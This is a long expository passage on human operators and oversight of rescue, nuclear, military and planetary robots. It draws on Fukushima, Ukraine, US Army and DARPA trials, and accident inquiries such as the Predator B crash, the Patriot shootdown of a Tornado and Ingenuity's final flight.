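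A partner may help a robot operator by talking with them about the task. *Task Performance Metrics in Human-Robot Interaction* (2004), by Burke, Murphy and colleagues, describes how their group films operators at work and codes each remark by speaker, listener, subject and purpose. In a study of 28 operators, those who talked more with their teammates about the task had better situation awareness and found the victim more often. This correlation doesn't show whether talking helped them understand the scene or whether understanding the scene gave them more to talk about.

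The first explanation fits how operators spend their time. In collapsed buildings, ground robots move only 51% of the time, and only 44% of what the operator does relates directly to navigation, according to Murphy, Tadokoro and colleagues in *Search and Rescue Robotics*. Operators spend much of the remaining effort working out what the picture shows. In a 16-hour drill at a partly collapsed warehouse, five operators turned to teammates for help with this, and together they compared the robot's view with what they already knew about the building. With two people, one can think about how to get the robot down a drop without tangling its rope while the other considers whether a grey shape is a sleeve.

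However, extra viewers can still miss what is in the picture, as a whole group did with the head and the hand in the steel beam. A second person may be most useful with a specific job, such as interpreting the picture while the first person drives, but the ninefold figure does not show whether this is true.

### Vehicles plus payloads plus one

Murphy and Burke turned this experience into a rule for the smallest safe crew:

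people = vehicles + payloads + 1

A payload is the equipment a vehicle carries to do its job, such as a camera or a gas detector, and someone has to operate it and interpret the results. The extra person handles safety. One drone with one camera therefore needs three people. CRASAR arrived at the same crew when it flew a small helicopter drone around damaged buildings for eight days, three months after Hurricane Katrina in 2005. Murphy and colleagues describe a pilot, a mission specialist who took the pictures and a flight director who served as safety officer.

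Each person has to look at something different. A pilot holding a drone a few metres from a wall cannot also study a crack on a screen. While the pilot and the person studying the screen concentrate, neither is likely to notice a power line behind the drone or a resident walking underneath it.

For five robots with one camera each, the formula gives 5 + 5 + 1 = 11 people, whereas the worked example of fan-out gave one operator. Fan-out covers only the attention needed to keep the robots working. It leaves out the people who interpret the pictures, handle the tethers and protect bystanders, much as the headline about one commander and 100 robots left out the spotters and battery changers.

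Murphy and Burke's formula isn't a fixed law, because their method is to identify which roles one person could safely combine and which ones software could take over. A drone that reliably avoided walls by itself, for example, might not need a full-time pilot. They derived the formula by analysing roles in real rescue work and did not compare the accident rates of crews of different sizes, so it is better evidence of which tasks have to be done than of how many people are needed to do them.

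The cost of a second person at the screen also depends on who is paying. It may be small for a fire service, since rescuers already work in teams of two or more. A company that wants one employee to run 20 delivery robots would lose the whole benefit of that arrangement. Murphy doubted in 2004 that rescuers would want hundreds of insect-like robots reporting to a single operator, partly because it did not fit the way they work. A second team normally verifies a possible survivor before anyone digs. Murphy explains in Uncrewed Systems Technology's *Professor Robin Murphy* that construction engineers also need the robot's pictures, since freeing someone takes ten hours on average.

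### Inside Fukushima Daiichi

In March 2011, an earthquake and tsunami cut off power to the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan. The reactors in Units 1, 2 and 3 melted down, hydrogen explosions wrecked the buildings of Units 1, 3 and 4, and radiation made it too dangerous for people to inspect the damage inside. The thick concrete that shields people from radiation also blocks radio signals, so engineers fitted Quince, a tracked Japanese rescue robot, with a long communication cable. They also tested it for radiation resistance and modified the prototype several times, according to *Japan's Robots*.

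At the World Trade Center, a tether handler could feel the cable go tight. Nobody could stand beside Quince, so its operator also had to manage the cable from the screen. Nuclear Engineering International describes a display with seven video feeds, including one of the cable winder and one of the radiation meter's read-out. It also showed, as numbers, the robot's tilt, the position of its legs and the length of cable it had let out.

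Quince collected dust samples in the Unit 2 building in June 2011. In October it measured radiation on the fifth floor, but its cable snapped on the way back and the operators permanently lost contact. Two improved Quinces went to the plant in February 2012. Crews in New York had faced the same choice between cable and radio, where a tether tangled in steel bars and the only wireless robot lost its signal. With a cable, the operator can usually see a snag developing and respond. But the robot has to return by the route it came, so each extra corner on the way in is another place where the cable can catch on the way out.

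Operators at Fukushima also sent robots in pairs, so that one robot's camera could show the other from outside. The operator could then see, for example, a gripper approaching a door handle or a track about to catch on a step. Operators at the World Trade Center lacked this view. However, someone has to steer the second robot, and its cable, if it has one, can also snag. By Murphy and Burke's formula, two robots with one camera each require five people for a single task.

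At Fukushima, workers still had to enter the buildings to carry in the small reconnaissance robots, because rubble, temporary cables and hoses blocked the floors. Kawatsuma, Mimura and colleagues, in *Reconstruction of JAEA robots for the Fukushima NPP accidents emergency response*, describe how Japan's atomic energy agency rebuilt its robots as separate units that were easy to carry and assemble. This was meant to reduce the workers' radiation dose, since slower assembly meant longer exposure. *Emergency response by robots to Fukushima‐Daiichi accident* names organisation, the operating scheme and the way the equipment fitted together as the main lessons of the response, ahead of any single feature of the robots.

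The same kind of problem held up the first attempt to remove some of the estimated 880 tonnes of melted fuel debris in the reactors. Engineers spent years testing a large robotic arm on a full-scale mock-up, then chose a simpler telescopic device, like a fishing rod with a gripper, for the first sample from Unit 2. The plant's owner, Tokyo Electric Power Company, stopped the work on its first day in August 2024 because contractors had mixed up the order of the pipes that push the device forward. The operators started again in September but paused a week later when two of the device's four cameras stopped sending pictures to the control room. After workers replaced the cameras, the operators brought out a 0.7-gram fragment in November and a second, smaller one in April 2025.

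Autonomous retrieval would have needed the same pipes and cameras, so human control was not to blame for this pace. Stopping also did little harm, because the debris had already been there for 13 years, while carrying on with half the cameras could have jammed the device in the only opening. The pipe mistake happened during preparation, before the operators had moved anything, which suggests that the human role in such work extends beyond the robot's operators.

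### Autonomy that stayed switched off

Some early disaster robots had autonomous functions that nobody used. After Hurricane Katrina, CRASAR flew a small fixed-wing drone over parts of Mississippi that floods and fallen trees had cut off. The drone could follow waypoints by itself, but Murphy and colleagues report that the responders preferred to direct it as they watched, probably because what they saw in one picture determined where they wanted to look next. Waypoints are better suited to covering an area evenly than to following up a clue.

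Programmers had written functions for a robot called the Urban that let it turn itself upright, build maps and highlight skin colour, heat or movement for the operator. They could not easily transfer these functions to its successor, the PackBot, and rescue teams in New York rejected the PackBot for the rubble pile anyway because it was obviously still a prototype. A demonstration of the Urban at a fire academy a year before the New York response was therefore a poor guide to what an operator would have there.

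At the Sago coal mine in West Virginia in 2006, operators drove a robot weighing over 500 kilograms through air full of carbon monoxide and methane. It got stuck on the rails about 700 metres in, and the trapped miners were some 3 kilometres from the surface. Mine rescue still depends on operators. *Robots in mine search and rescue operations* finds that every robot it reviews requires a remote station with a control device such as a joystick, a video feed, sensor displays and an emergency stop. The designers evidently expect someone to be ready to take over, even if the robots can do some things alone.

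When Notre-Dame cathedral in Paris burned in April 2019, firefighters drove Colossus, a tracked robot with a water cannon, into the nave by remote control. The robot helped mainly by keeping people out from under the collapsing roof, and it didn't need to make any decisions to do that.

CRASAR's *The Legacy of 9/11 for Disaster Robotics* reports that robots have worked at 50 or more disasters worldwide. That is good evidence that responders find them useful, but it reveals little about autonomy, since the count would treat a drone that holds itself steady in the wind the same as one that plans its own search.

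### Operator error or design error

As of 2004, a ground rescue robot ran for an average of 20 hours between physical failures, short of the 96 hours that the US military proposed as a minimum for ground robots in cities. Murphy and colleagues interpret this as a breakdown every other shift. If failures occur at random at that rate, a robot has a 45% chance of breaking during a 12-hour shift, compared with 12% at the military's figure. Crews therefore bring two or three robots. With two, the chance of losing both during a shift would be about 20% if their failures were independent, but the same void can cause both to fail, as happened with the two that failed one after the other in the steel beam.

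Robinson and colleagues cite earlier research in which operators played a part in more than half of robot failures. Murphy and colleagues use "human error" for design failures as well as operator errors, so a high share of human error could include many cases in which the operator did nothing wrong. Better operators or more autonomy might therefore prevent fewer failures than one might expect from the earlier research.

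In January 2005, a robot lost a track on two runs at a mudslide in La Conchita, California. In the first, a root in the wet soil caught in the left track and pulled it off within two minutes. In the second, thick shag carpet did the same within four minutes. Someone logging these failures might attribute them to the operator for driving onto unsuitable ground. But the tracks were based on a design for smooth ventilation ducts, and the manufacturer and CRASAR had missed the weakness because they had not tested the robot in realistic conditions. Later that year, the same model successfully searched an apartment building in Mississippi, where the floor was smooth linoleum.

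A fairer way to assign the cause is to ask whether a different operator or a different machine would have changed the outcome. If most trained operators would make the same mistake with the same screen, the design is the better place to fix it. The operators who fiddled with the headlights were experienced and knew better, which suggests that the display was the problem. Laboratory experiments support this, since combining the map and video greatly reduced collisions. It is more the operator's fault when an operator ignores a clear tilt warning and rolls the robot, but the small robots at the World Trade Center had no tilt sensor to provide such a warning.

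Disaster records can rarely show whether another operator or screen would have changed the result, because nobody repeats the run. They also lack a comparison group, because robots usually search places that people and dogs cannot enter. Murphy's main measure of success in New York was that rescuers accepted the robots. Acceptance affects whether rescuers use robots again, but it does not show that the robots saved time or lives. By 2006, no robot was known to have found a survivor at a disaster.

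The record also covers failures unevenly. Scientists from CRASAR or its Japanese counterpart ran most of the early deployments, and they published their robots' breakdowns, including the two at La Conchita. Manufacturers and fire brigades have less reason to publish theirs. Even the World Trade Center archive has gaps, because someone recorded over the tapes of two runs on 12 September and the police did not allow filming outside the rubble. A failure rate per run also leaves out the four deployments in which the robots never entered the rubble, usually because the site was too dangerous for the people who had to carry them there.

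## The record of military unmanned vehicles

Armies, like rescuers, want ground robots because they can go where a person would probably be hurt. On a battlefield, though, an enemy is also trying to cut the robot's communication link, fool its cameras and destroy it. The people who know how often these attacks succeed have good reasons not to disclose this, so the public record consists mainly of war reporting, accounts of demonstrations and companies' descriptions of their own products. This record gives a fair idea of what operators do, but it rarely shows how often they had to intervene.

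### The people behind a ground robot in Ukraine

Much of the recent experience comes from Ukraine. The retired Australian general Mick Ryan writes in *Robotic Ground Combat and Future War* (2026) that ground robots there watch the enemy, lay mines, carry supplies and evacuate the wounded. Both sides have also used them as remote-controlled bombs. In December 2024, Ukrainian forces attacked Russian positions near the village of Lyptsi with dozens of ground vehicles, supported by small drones that pilots steer using an onboard camera. Some of the ground vehicles cleared mines and others fired machine guns. Ryan does not count this as a fully autonomous attack, because the vehicles needed human operators.

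Missions like these involve at least five kinds of work. One person may do several of them, and the arrangement surely differs between units.

| Job | On a supply run | In an attack with a machine-gun vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Choose a route, a time and a place to unload | Choose a firing position and coordinate with drones and infantry |
| Driving | Steer around craters, mud and wreckage | Steer into position, perhaps in view of the enemy |
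| Watching | Look for trouble beyond the robot's own camera | Look for targets, friendly troops and civilians |
| Maintaining | Charge batteries, repair tracks, load cargo | The same, plus loading the gun and clearing jams |
| Authorising force | Not needed | Decide whether to attack a particular target |

Under Murphy and Burke's staffing rule for disaster robots, one vehicle with one gun needs three people. Adding a camera drone to show the driver what is behind the next hedge raises the crew to five, not counting anyone who repairs the machines. These figures are estimates of the work involved, not counts of Ukrainian soldiers, because commanders at war may well accept a smaller crew than a rescue team would.

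Firing the gun and authorising the shot can also be separate jobs. Ryan describes people operating the vehicles at Lyptsi but does not say whether the operator or a commander chose the targets. An operator may see only the gun camera's picture, while a commander may know that a friendly patrol has just entered the next trench.

### Why people still steer

Driving across country is in some ways harder to automate than flying, because a ground vehicle can hit obstacles or sink into soft ground. The National Research Council's *Interfaces for Ground and Air Military Robots* (2005) summarises a workshop at which engineers explained that ground vehicles need more detailed imagery than aircraft. Limited bandwidth restricted how much detail could reach the operator. Laser scanners also had difficulty detecting holes.

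A robot with a good scanner can still get stuck in mud, just as Perseverance's software has trouble with sand. A stuck rover can wait for weeks, but a robot stuck in a Ukrainian field may be in view of enemy drones. Its operator can try rocking it back and forth or steering a different way. If that fails, someone has to tow it out, walk to it or abandon it.

Jamming can break the link through which an operator steers a robot, and it can also block the satellite-navigation signals that a robot uses to follow a stored route. Without those signals, a robot with only simple automation cannot determine its position, while an operator whose video still works can steer by landmarks such as a hedge or a burnt-out truck. To operate when both the link and satellite navigation are jammed, a robot has to recognise its surroundings with its own sensors and computers.

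Laser scanners cost money, and armies lose a lot of robots. Many American ground vehicles are more complicated than the "attritable" ones (cheap enough to lose) that Kyiv is buying (Croxton, 2026, *Pentagon is beginning to follow Ukraine into wider use of ground robots*). For a vehicle that may survive only a few trips, a camera, a radio and a practised operator could easily be better value than a laser scanner.

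Software was doing most of the driving on test ranges two decades ago. At the workshop in November 2004, Charles Shoemaker of the US Army Research Laboratory described 600 kilometres of runs by experimental vehicles. The vehicles drove themselves for 93% of the distance at Fort Indiantown Gap and 96% in an urban area, sometimes going 7 kilometres without input. They were autonomous for about 88% of the running time, and human interventions lasted one to three minutes.

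The share of time is more useful for staffing. If interventions took up the other 12% and averaged two minutes each, a vehicle needed help about every 17 minutes. The fan-out formula then gives 1/0.12, or about eight vehicles per operator. This is an upper limit that covers only the work of driving, with no enemy present. The same figures imply that vehicles moved only 30% to 55% as fast under human control as they did on their own, presumably because people took over at the worst spots.

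### Dependence on satellites

A satellite terminal lets an operator control a vehicle far beyond the range of a local radio. Meduza's *How Ukraine’s military uses Starlink* (2026) describes the command and communications of Ukraine's forces as directly dependent on Starlink, the satellite internet service of the American company SpaceX. Limits that took effect in early 2026 cut off fast-moving terminals because Russian units were using them to guide drones, including against traffic on a main Ukrainian supply road. Ukrainian terminals kept working because they had access to Starshield, SpaceX's military service.

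On 14 October 2026, Ukrainian drones started losing their Starlink connections as well. Militarnyi's *Restrictions on Starlink* (2026) reports that SpaceX restricted the service without warning at the White House's request, though a specialist at a Ukrainian charity told the outlet he could not rule out a software glitch. Officials reported dropouts of 10 to 20 seconds and said the limits complicated logistics, according to The Straits Times' *Ukraine says SpaceX limits Starlink operations, disrupting military* (2026). Troops near Huliaipole cancelled some drone missions, according to NV's *Ukrainian drones lose Starlink signal at speeds as low as 110 km/h* (2026).

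The reports disagree about the speed at which links failed.

| Report | Speed at which links failed |
|---|---|
| Meduza | Above 160 km/h on 14 October, 60–80 km/h on 15 October, then higher again |
| Militarnyi | 72–161 km/h, varying between units and types of vehicle; threshold raised to 160 km/h on 15 October |
| NV | As low as 110 km/h on 14 October |

Some of the disagreement may reflect real differences between terminals. Either way, crews could not plan around an unannounced limit that seemed to change from day to day. Militarnyi reported that service had not fully recovered by 16 October.

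The documented harm was to flying drones. A ground robot crossing a field at 10 kilometres an hour would have stayed far below the lowest reported speed limit, so the restrictions probably did not cut it off directly. A short dropout also matters less at that speed, because in 20 seconds the robot travels about 55 metres and can stop, while a drone flying at 75 kilometres an hour travels about 420 metres. Ground robots may have been affected indirectly, for example if a drone meant to scout their route could not fly. The officials' remark about logistics doesn't establish this, since it could refer to coordinating ordinary trucks.

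A complete cut-off would affect slow vehicles too. A crew can sometimes escape local jamming by changing frequency or moving an antenna, but neither would help if the supplier switched off the service along the whole front. The robot would need another radio or have to follow its lost-link behaviour. One Ukrainian drone battalion told Militarnyi that "we all knew that sooner or later this day would come" and pointed to systems that do not need Starlink.

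### Clearing a lane at Fort Bragg

In American experiments in 2026, software did more of the driving. From 17 to 28 August, the US Army's 20th Engineer Brigade ran Project Sandhills 2.0 at Fort Bragg in North Carolina to practise breaching, which means opening a lane through mines and other obstacles, often under enemy fire. *XVIII Airborne Corps Tests Emerging Autonomous Attritable Systems for Today’s Battlefield* (Allums, 2026) reports that soldiers built digital routes and sent autonomous trucks along them to make the breach. Another vehicle fired a line charge, a long string of explosives that a rocket pulls across the obstacle.

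The soldiers' role in driving was similar to that of Perseverance's planners, except that soldiers a few kilometres away can see problems as they happen, provided the communications link is working.

A separate truck protected the others from drones. Its turret tracked the drones by sound and camera, and a person had to authorise the use of its weapon. Allums reports that the truck locked onto drones and shot them down "within seconds". Speed is valuable because a drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour gets 140 metres closer during a five-second check. But a person can confirm little more in a few seconds than that the marked object is a drone and not a bird. It is also unclear whether the operator approved each shot, which would put them in the loop, or gave permission for a period of time, which would leave them on the loop at best.

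Allums does not say how many people there were per vehicle or how often anyone intervened. Industry developers worked alongside the soldiers, so the trial does not show that an engineer unit could run the trucks by itself. Allums calls the trucks autonomous, but the project's operations officer, Captain Denny Drummey, calls them "semi-autonomous F-250s" (Ford pickups), so it is unclear which label is right.

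*How autonomous weapons are changing the way brigades fight* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that in July the Army chose four companies to build prototypes that can breach minefields under fire while their operators are out of sight. An assessment is due in early 2027. It should count stalls and the time needed to clear them, as well as the lanes opened, because a truck that stalls halfway along a lane can block everything behind it.

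### Four vehicles at Fort Knox

On 15 October at Fort Knox, Kentucky, DARPA tested four ground vehicles from its RACER programme, which develops software for driving off-road without a human driver. The team had spent about five years on the software and wanted the vehicles to match the speed of human drivers on difficult ground, according to the Taiwanese news report *美國防部測試人機協作戰車 AI偵測目標人類握攻擊權* (商傳媒, 2026).

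Campbell and Slayton (2026), in *Army tests autonomous robots that hunt enemy targets*, describe a test in which an operator received a satellite image of a simulated threat and sent four vehicles to investigate. One climbed a hill while the other three waited. Halfway up, it detected a possible target and stopped. Two of the others moved forward in support, and a simulated rocket strike then hit a target about 270 metres away. The operator could review what the vehicles had found and decide whether to launch an explosive drone at it.

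Jason Gregory, DARPA's technical adviser, said the robots did all the moving and detecting but would not fire until a human gave the order. Tom's Hardware reports in *Pentagon tests pack hunting with autonomous war robots* that DARPA also said the operator "has to approve any type of engagement".

| | Fort Bragg, August 2026 | Fort Knox, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What the software did | Followed routes that soldiers had built; tracked drones | Drove off-road; detected a possible target and stopped |
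| What people did | Built routes, sent out trucks, authorised the counter-drone weapon | Sent the vehicles to search, reviewed finds, authorised the attack |
| People per vehicle | Not disclosed | One operator for four vehicles; support crew not disclosed |
| Interventions | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |

One operator for four vehicles does not establish a fan-out of four. Only one vehicle moved at first, so the operator did not initially have four active vehicles to manage. The ratio also leaves out the people who prepared and repaired the vehicles and kept the range safe. It would be impressive if nobody touched the controls between the satellite image and the order to fire, but the published account could read the same if engineers had to restart the software three times on the way up the hill.

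The basic idea dates back to at least 2004, when Shoemaker described a similar arrangement in which an aircraft would detect a change, such as the location of a target, and a ground vehicle would drive there by itself. At Fort Knox, a satellite supplied the first clue instead. DARPA planned another test for December to find out what soldiers think of the vehicles. That test should be more informative if the soldiers run the vehicles without the developers' help.

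Neither experiment, as reported, included a run in which someone deliberately cut the link. A truck that stores its route on board could in principle keep following it after losing the signal, but these trials do not establish whether it would do so safely on a battlefield. Stopping is usually the cautious choice for a rover, but it may leave a military vehicle in plain view. Driving on may take the vehicle towards troops who have moved since it set out.

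Tracking a target that an operator has already chosen is easier than finding one. The software only has to match an object from one image to the next, so it can keep a camera or weapon pointed at a truck through a brief loss of signal. It can still follow the wrong truck if the target passes behind a barn and a different one comes out.

### Where driving ends and force begins

At Fort Knox, the decision to use force seems easy to separate from navigation, because the vehicle drove, stopped and reported, and a person decided what happened next. In terms of the four functions described by Parasuraman and colleagues, information acquisition was highly automated, but the choice to attack was not.

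The analysis in between is harder to assign to either the software or the operator. Software decided which object on the hillside was worth stopping for, and the operator then judged it from pictures the vehicle had taken. If the vehicle had driven past a real target, or stopped at an angle from which an ambulance looked like an army truck, the operator's decision would have been worse, even though a human still made it. Human approval alone is a weak safeguard, as shown in 2003, when Patriot missile crews shot down friendly aircraft.

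Driving the remote-controlled bombs that Ryan describes is almost the same act as attacking with them. A person steering one can turn it away at the last moment. If software follows the route instead, the real decision to use force comes when someone sends the vehicle out, unless the link survives and the operator has to confirm the attack at the end. An engineer who adds route-following as a navigation feature could therefore move the last human decision half an hour earlier without changing the explosive or its trigger.

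A breaching truck poses a milder version of this problem. Its explosives are meant for mines, but friendly soldiers may be waiting a short distance behind it. Allums does not say who triggered the line charge at Fort Bragg or what that person could see.

### How much the operator should give up

The case for more autonomy is strongest where the communication link is unreliable. A robot that needs constant steering is useless when the enemy jams its link, but one that steers itself can continue along its route. It also needs to send much less data, which was one of the Army's reasons for autonomy in 2004. Some tasks, such as shooting down drones, also leave very little time for a person to act.

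Operators are scarce as well. Oliverio cites two retired soldiers, Colonel Dave Rowland and Command Sergeant Major Brian Hester, who argue that autonomy matters only when an army has enough machines to change how a whole brigade fights. With three people per vehicle, 200 vehicles would require 600 people, a large part of a brigade of a few thousand. With one operator for every four vehicles, they would require 50, plus the people who maintain them. The one-to-four ratio makes large numbers of robots attractive, but the Fort Knox test is weak evidence for it.

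Human oversight is most valuable for judging targets. Suppose a vehicle's software examines 1,000 objects, ten of which are enemy vehicles. It recognises nine of the ten and mistakes 2% of the other objects for targets. Even with this low error rate, it produces nine correct alerts and about 20 false ones. If the enemy also puts out 50 decoys and half fool the software, only about one alert in six is correct.

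An operator looking at the same picture as the software may fall for the same decoy. People help most when they have information the software lacks, such as where a friendly patrol is or that the enemy used inflatable tanks in this valley last week. The same advantage may explain why Mercado's participants caught so much wrong advice. The National Research Council goes further in its summary, calling it essential to keep operators in the control loop against an intelligent adversary because such an opponent makes events hard to predict. That remains true, although software has improved enormously since 2005.

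Defense and Munitions describes soldiers using ULTRA, a ground vehicle from the American company Overland AI, and quotes praise for its "real independence from the operator". It also reports that some operators gave vehicles new tasks mid-mission in response to enemy activity. This is a good reason to build software that accepts new orders quickly and to keep an operator available to give them.

Recovery depends on what the robot is carrying. A commander can accept losing a cheap truck full of water, so its software can allow more risk and its operator can stop trying to recover it sooner. If a robot is evacuating a wounded soldier, somebody has to be ready to take over or go and fetch it, however cheap the robot was.

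For driving, these considerations mostly favour automation with a person available for difficult stretches. Weapons are harder because, if a person must approve firing, an enemy can stop the robot from firing by jamming the link. Commanders will therefore be tempted to drop the approval requirement where jamming is worst. But a robot that has been out of contact for ten minutes has outdated information about where friendly forces are, so commanders will be most tempted to drop the requirement when a mistaken shot is most likely to hit their own side.

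### What armies and sellers leave out

If an army published how often its robots needed help, an enemy could tell how much it would gain by jamming them. Some secrecy is therefore reasonable, but it leaves outsiders with a selection of successes. If a unit releases 50 videos of completed supply runs, its robots may have succeeded in 50 of 60 attempts or in 50 of 500. Some failures, such as a robot sinking in a ditch at night, may also leave no useful video.

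The robots' contribution is also hard to isolate in large operations. In September 2026, Ukraine's armed forces disclosed Operation Vivaldi, a campaign to push back Russian gains around Lyman. Ryan presents it as evidence that ground robots are becoming an essential part of successful attacks. He may be right, but the robots worked alongside infantry and other forces, and much of the early information about results came from the commander of the corps involved.

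Accounts of American trials have a different bias, because their writers often have something to promote. Allums's article, which the Army published on 26 August, two days before the exercise ended, already described the clearing of obstacles as successful. DARPA's summary of RACER, *RACER's finish line* (2026), has the subtitle "How DARPA's autonomy program revolutionized off-road robotics". Reports of the Fort Knox test also differ on who asked for it. Campbell and Slayton name US European Command, while Tom's Hardware refers to European allies.

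Companies' claims are often hard to test. *ARX Robotics validates GEREON autonomous fleet in major US Army trials* (Singsit, 2026) reports that the firm demonstrated the "operational potential" of its vehicles at a large Army experiment, but almost any outcome would fit that description. The article on ULTRA is more specific. It reports that operators planned two simultaneous missions, with more than 20 checkpoints, in under three minutes, or less than nine seconds per checkpoint. This suggests a fast interface, but a buyer would also want to know how many of the checkpoints were in sensible places and how many the vehicles reached without help.

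More demonstrations alone will not fix this. *U.S. military gearing up for unmanned ground vehicle demo* (Harper, 2026) reports that the Pentagon scheduled another, GroundBreaker 1, for mid-October in North Dakota. Organisers could make these events far more useful by publishing the distance driven, the share of time under human control, the length of each intervention and the number of people on site. These figures would not reveal where a vehicle goes in wartime, and Shoemaker gave most of them publicly in 2004.

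## Accident investigations

Investigators can obtain recordings, training files and maintenance logs that armies and companies seldom publish voluntarily. A good accident report can show what a machine was doing at a given second, what its operator believed and what the operator could still have done. Most of the thorough reports concern aircraft and weapons, because the loss of a ground robot such as Quince, whose cable snapped at Fukushima, rarely leads to a public inquiry.

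### A lever with two functions

On the night of 25 April 2006, a Predator B, an unmanned aircraft with a 20-metre wingspan, was patrolling the Arizona border for US Customs and Border Protection (CBP). A pilot employed by the manufacturer, General Atomics, flew it from one of two nearly identical consoles in a ground station, while a Border Patrol agent operated the camera from the other.

Each console had a lever whose function depended on which console was flying the aircraft. At the pilot's console, the forward position kept the engine's fuel valve open and the middle position closed it. At the camera console, the lever adjusted the camera's iris, and operators normally left it in the middle. If the pilot switched to the camera console without first moving its lever forward, he would shut off the fuel.

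In its *Brief of Accident* (2007), the National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reports that a pilot's console froze soon after he began his second turn at the controls at 3 a.m. The checklist required him to match the levers before switching consoles, but he was in a hurry and did not use it.

| Time | Aircraft | What the crew believed | What they could still do |
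|---|---|---|---|
| 03:32:57 | Control passes to the second console, and its lever cuts the fuel | The second console will restore control | Switch back or move the lever |
| 03:33:01 | The engine-failure warning appears | The pilot sees the aircraft losing height but does not know why | Move the lever forward and restart the engine |
| 03:35:03 | All data and video stop reaching the ground | The second console has frozen too, so the aircraft should fly its lost-link route | Reconnect before the aircraft drops out of radio range |
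| About 03:50 | The aircraft hits a hillside | The crew do not know where it is | Nothing |

The pilot and a technician had cut the link on purpose. This would have been sensible if both consoles really had frozen, because the aircraft was designed to fly a set route after losing its link until someone reconnected. But it could not stay in the air without a running engine. To save its battery, the aircraft shut down its satellite link, which the automatic ignition needed to work. It crashed within 100 yards of a house, injuring nobody.

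The second console was working throughout. In its *Safety Recommendation* (2007), the NTSB concluded that the pilot should have been able to restart the engine if he had quickly recognised the failure. He had about two minutes before the data stopped. But the upper screen of the camera console showed no engine data, and the lower screen mixed the engine warning with several others. Every fault set off the same tone, which the technician took to mean that the satellite link had failed.

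The NTSB named the pilot's failure to use the checklist and the absence of an instructor as the probable causes. CBP had approved him only with an instructor in the ground station, but the instructor was in a nearby hangar, and the pilot called him by mobile phone. The pilot had 519 hours on an earlier Predator, whose console had no such lever to match, and 27 hours on this model. His training record showed no completed lesson on handing over control in flight.

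A checklist is a weak safeguard because it relies on a hurried person remembering that a lever has changed its function. Engineers later proposed blocking the transfer whenever the lever positions did not match. This is better, but the pilot would need an override in case a frozen console could not transmit its lever's position. Training should also include a handover with a frozen screen, ideally in a simulator. No Predator B simulator existed at the time, so pilots trained on the real aircraft.

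An instructor in the room might have helped, but a second person can also make things worse. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Report* describes the loss of another aircraft of this type, an Air Force MQ-9, in September 2023. The pilot correctly identified a failed generator but then made numerous checklist errors, and a supervisor added to the confusion with advice suited to a worse fault. The aircraft had enough power to fly back to its base by itself, and the crew could have saved it by setting the base as its emergency destination before the link failed. Instead, they left it circling over the sea, where it ran out of fuel more than two hours later. In both crashes, someone assigned only to read out the checklist might have been more useful than someone with general authority.

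### One minute to question a radar symbol

In the 2003 shootings by Patriot, an American air and missile defence system, the operators had the authority to hold fire but little information to justify doing so. Shortly before 3 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, a Patriot crew in Kuwait was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when its radar display showed an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, coming straight towards it. The object was a British Tornado jet returning from Iraq.

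The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry. Patriot's computer classified objects by their flight path and other characteristics, using criteria broad enough to cover anti-radiation missiles worldwide. The Tornado met these criteria as it began its descent. It also failed to answer the electronic signal used to identify friendly aircraft, probably because its identification equipment had lost power, and its crew did not know about the fault. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They believed they were under attack and shot the Tornado down, killing both airmen.

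The computer had already used the missing reply as one of its reasons for classifying the Tornado as a missile, so the missing reply seemed to confirm the danger but was not independent evidence of it. The crew needed information from elsewhere, such as the wider picture of air traffic at battalion headquarters. Their main communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery.

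The crew could also have waited, and the inquiry judged that the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. But a crew that believed the symbol would have thought that waiting put their own lives at risk. Their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system, and had not focused on recognising false alarms.

US Central Command found that the Patriot crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules, according to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). It attributed the misidentification to the Tornado's faulty equipment. The British inquiry also blamed the classification criteria, the rules for firing, and the crew's training and poor communications. The British explanation seems more complete, because identification equipment will sometimes fail and a safe system must allow for that. The Register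 (2004) reports that on 2 April, Patriots shot down a US Navy F/A-18C returning to its carrier, killing Lieutenant Nathan White.

The Tornado case differs from ordinary automation bias because this crew had very little else to check. A second confirmation button would not have helped. A better console would show which observations led to the classification and how well other explanations, such as a descending aircraft, fit the object. Crews also need to practise with false alarms, or they will learn to fire whenever the symbol appears.

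More decision time helps only if new information arrives during it, and the Tornado's changing path would probably have provided some. Commanders could also have made the decision easier beforehand by narrowing the criteria to the missiles Iraq was known to have. A stricter rule might forbid a battery with poor communications from firing at certain kinds of target, but it could leave the crew defenceless against a real missile.

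After the inquiry, the head of the RAF's Strike Command recommended that aircrews check their identification equipment with a controller after every take-off. He also wanted a cockpit warning for every type of failure. These measures would catch the fault early enough to deal with it, so that a missile crew would not have to work it out in a minute.

### Twelve seconds above the sand

Perseverance carried Ingenuity, a helicopter weighing less than 2 kilograms, to Mars. Its engineers planned up to five test flights, but the helicopter made 72 in almost three years. It followed waypoints by itself. *The Ingenuity Mars Helicopter Specified and Analyzed* (2025) explains that the helicopter estimated its position and motion by combining readings from motion sensors and an altimeter with images from a downward-facing camera. The software tracked ground features in the images to correct errors that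 built up in the other measurements.

This worked well over flat ground with plenty of pebbles. By late 2023, the helicopter had reached steep sand ripples with few features to track. On Flight 71, on 6 January 2024, it made an emergency landing while moving sideways at 2.5 metres a second, five times the speed it was built to withstand, according to SpaceNews. It seemed undamaged. The team planned Flight 72, on 18 January, as a short vertical hop to check the helicopter and locate it.

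According to NASA JPL's *NASA Performs First Aircraft Accident Investigation on Another World* (2024), Ingenuity climbed to 12 metres, hovered and began to descend after 19 seconds. About a second later, its navigation software could no longer find enough surface features. By 32 seconds, the helicopter was on the ground and had lost contact. It had probably hit a slope while moving sideways. Håvard Grip, the helicopter's first pilot, explains in CBS News' *Lessons learned from Ingenuity Mars helicopter will play into designs* that it whipped round to align with the slope, which bent the fast-spinning blades until they broke.

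It is not certain why the blades broke. Engineers first suspected that they had struck the ground, but all four had broken at about the same place, which suggested a similar load on each. SpaceNews reports that the team still could not rule out fatigue or hidden damage from Flight 71, either of which might have broken the blades just before landing.

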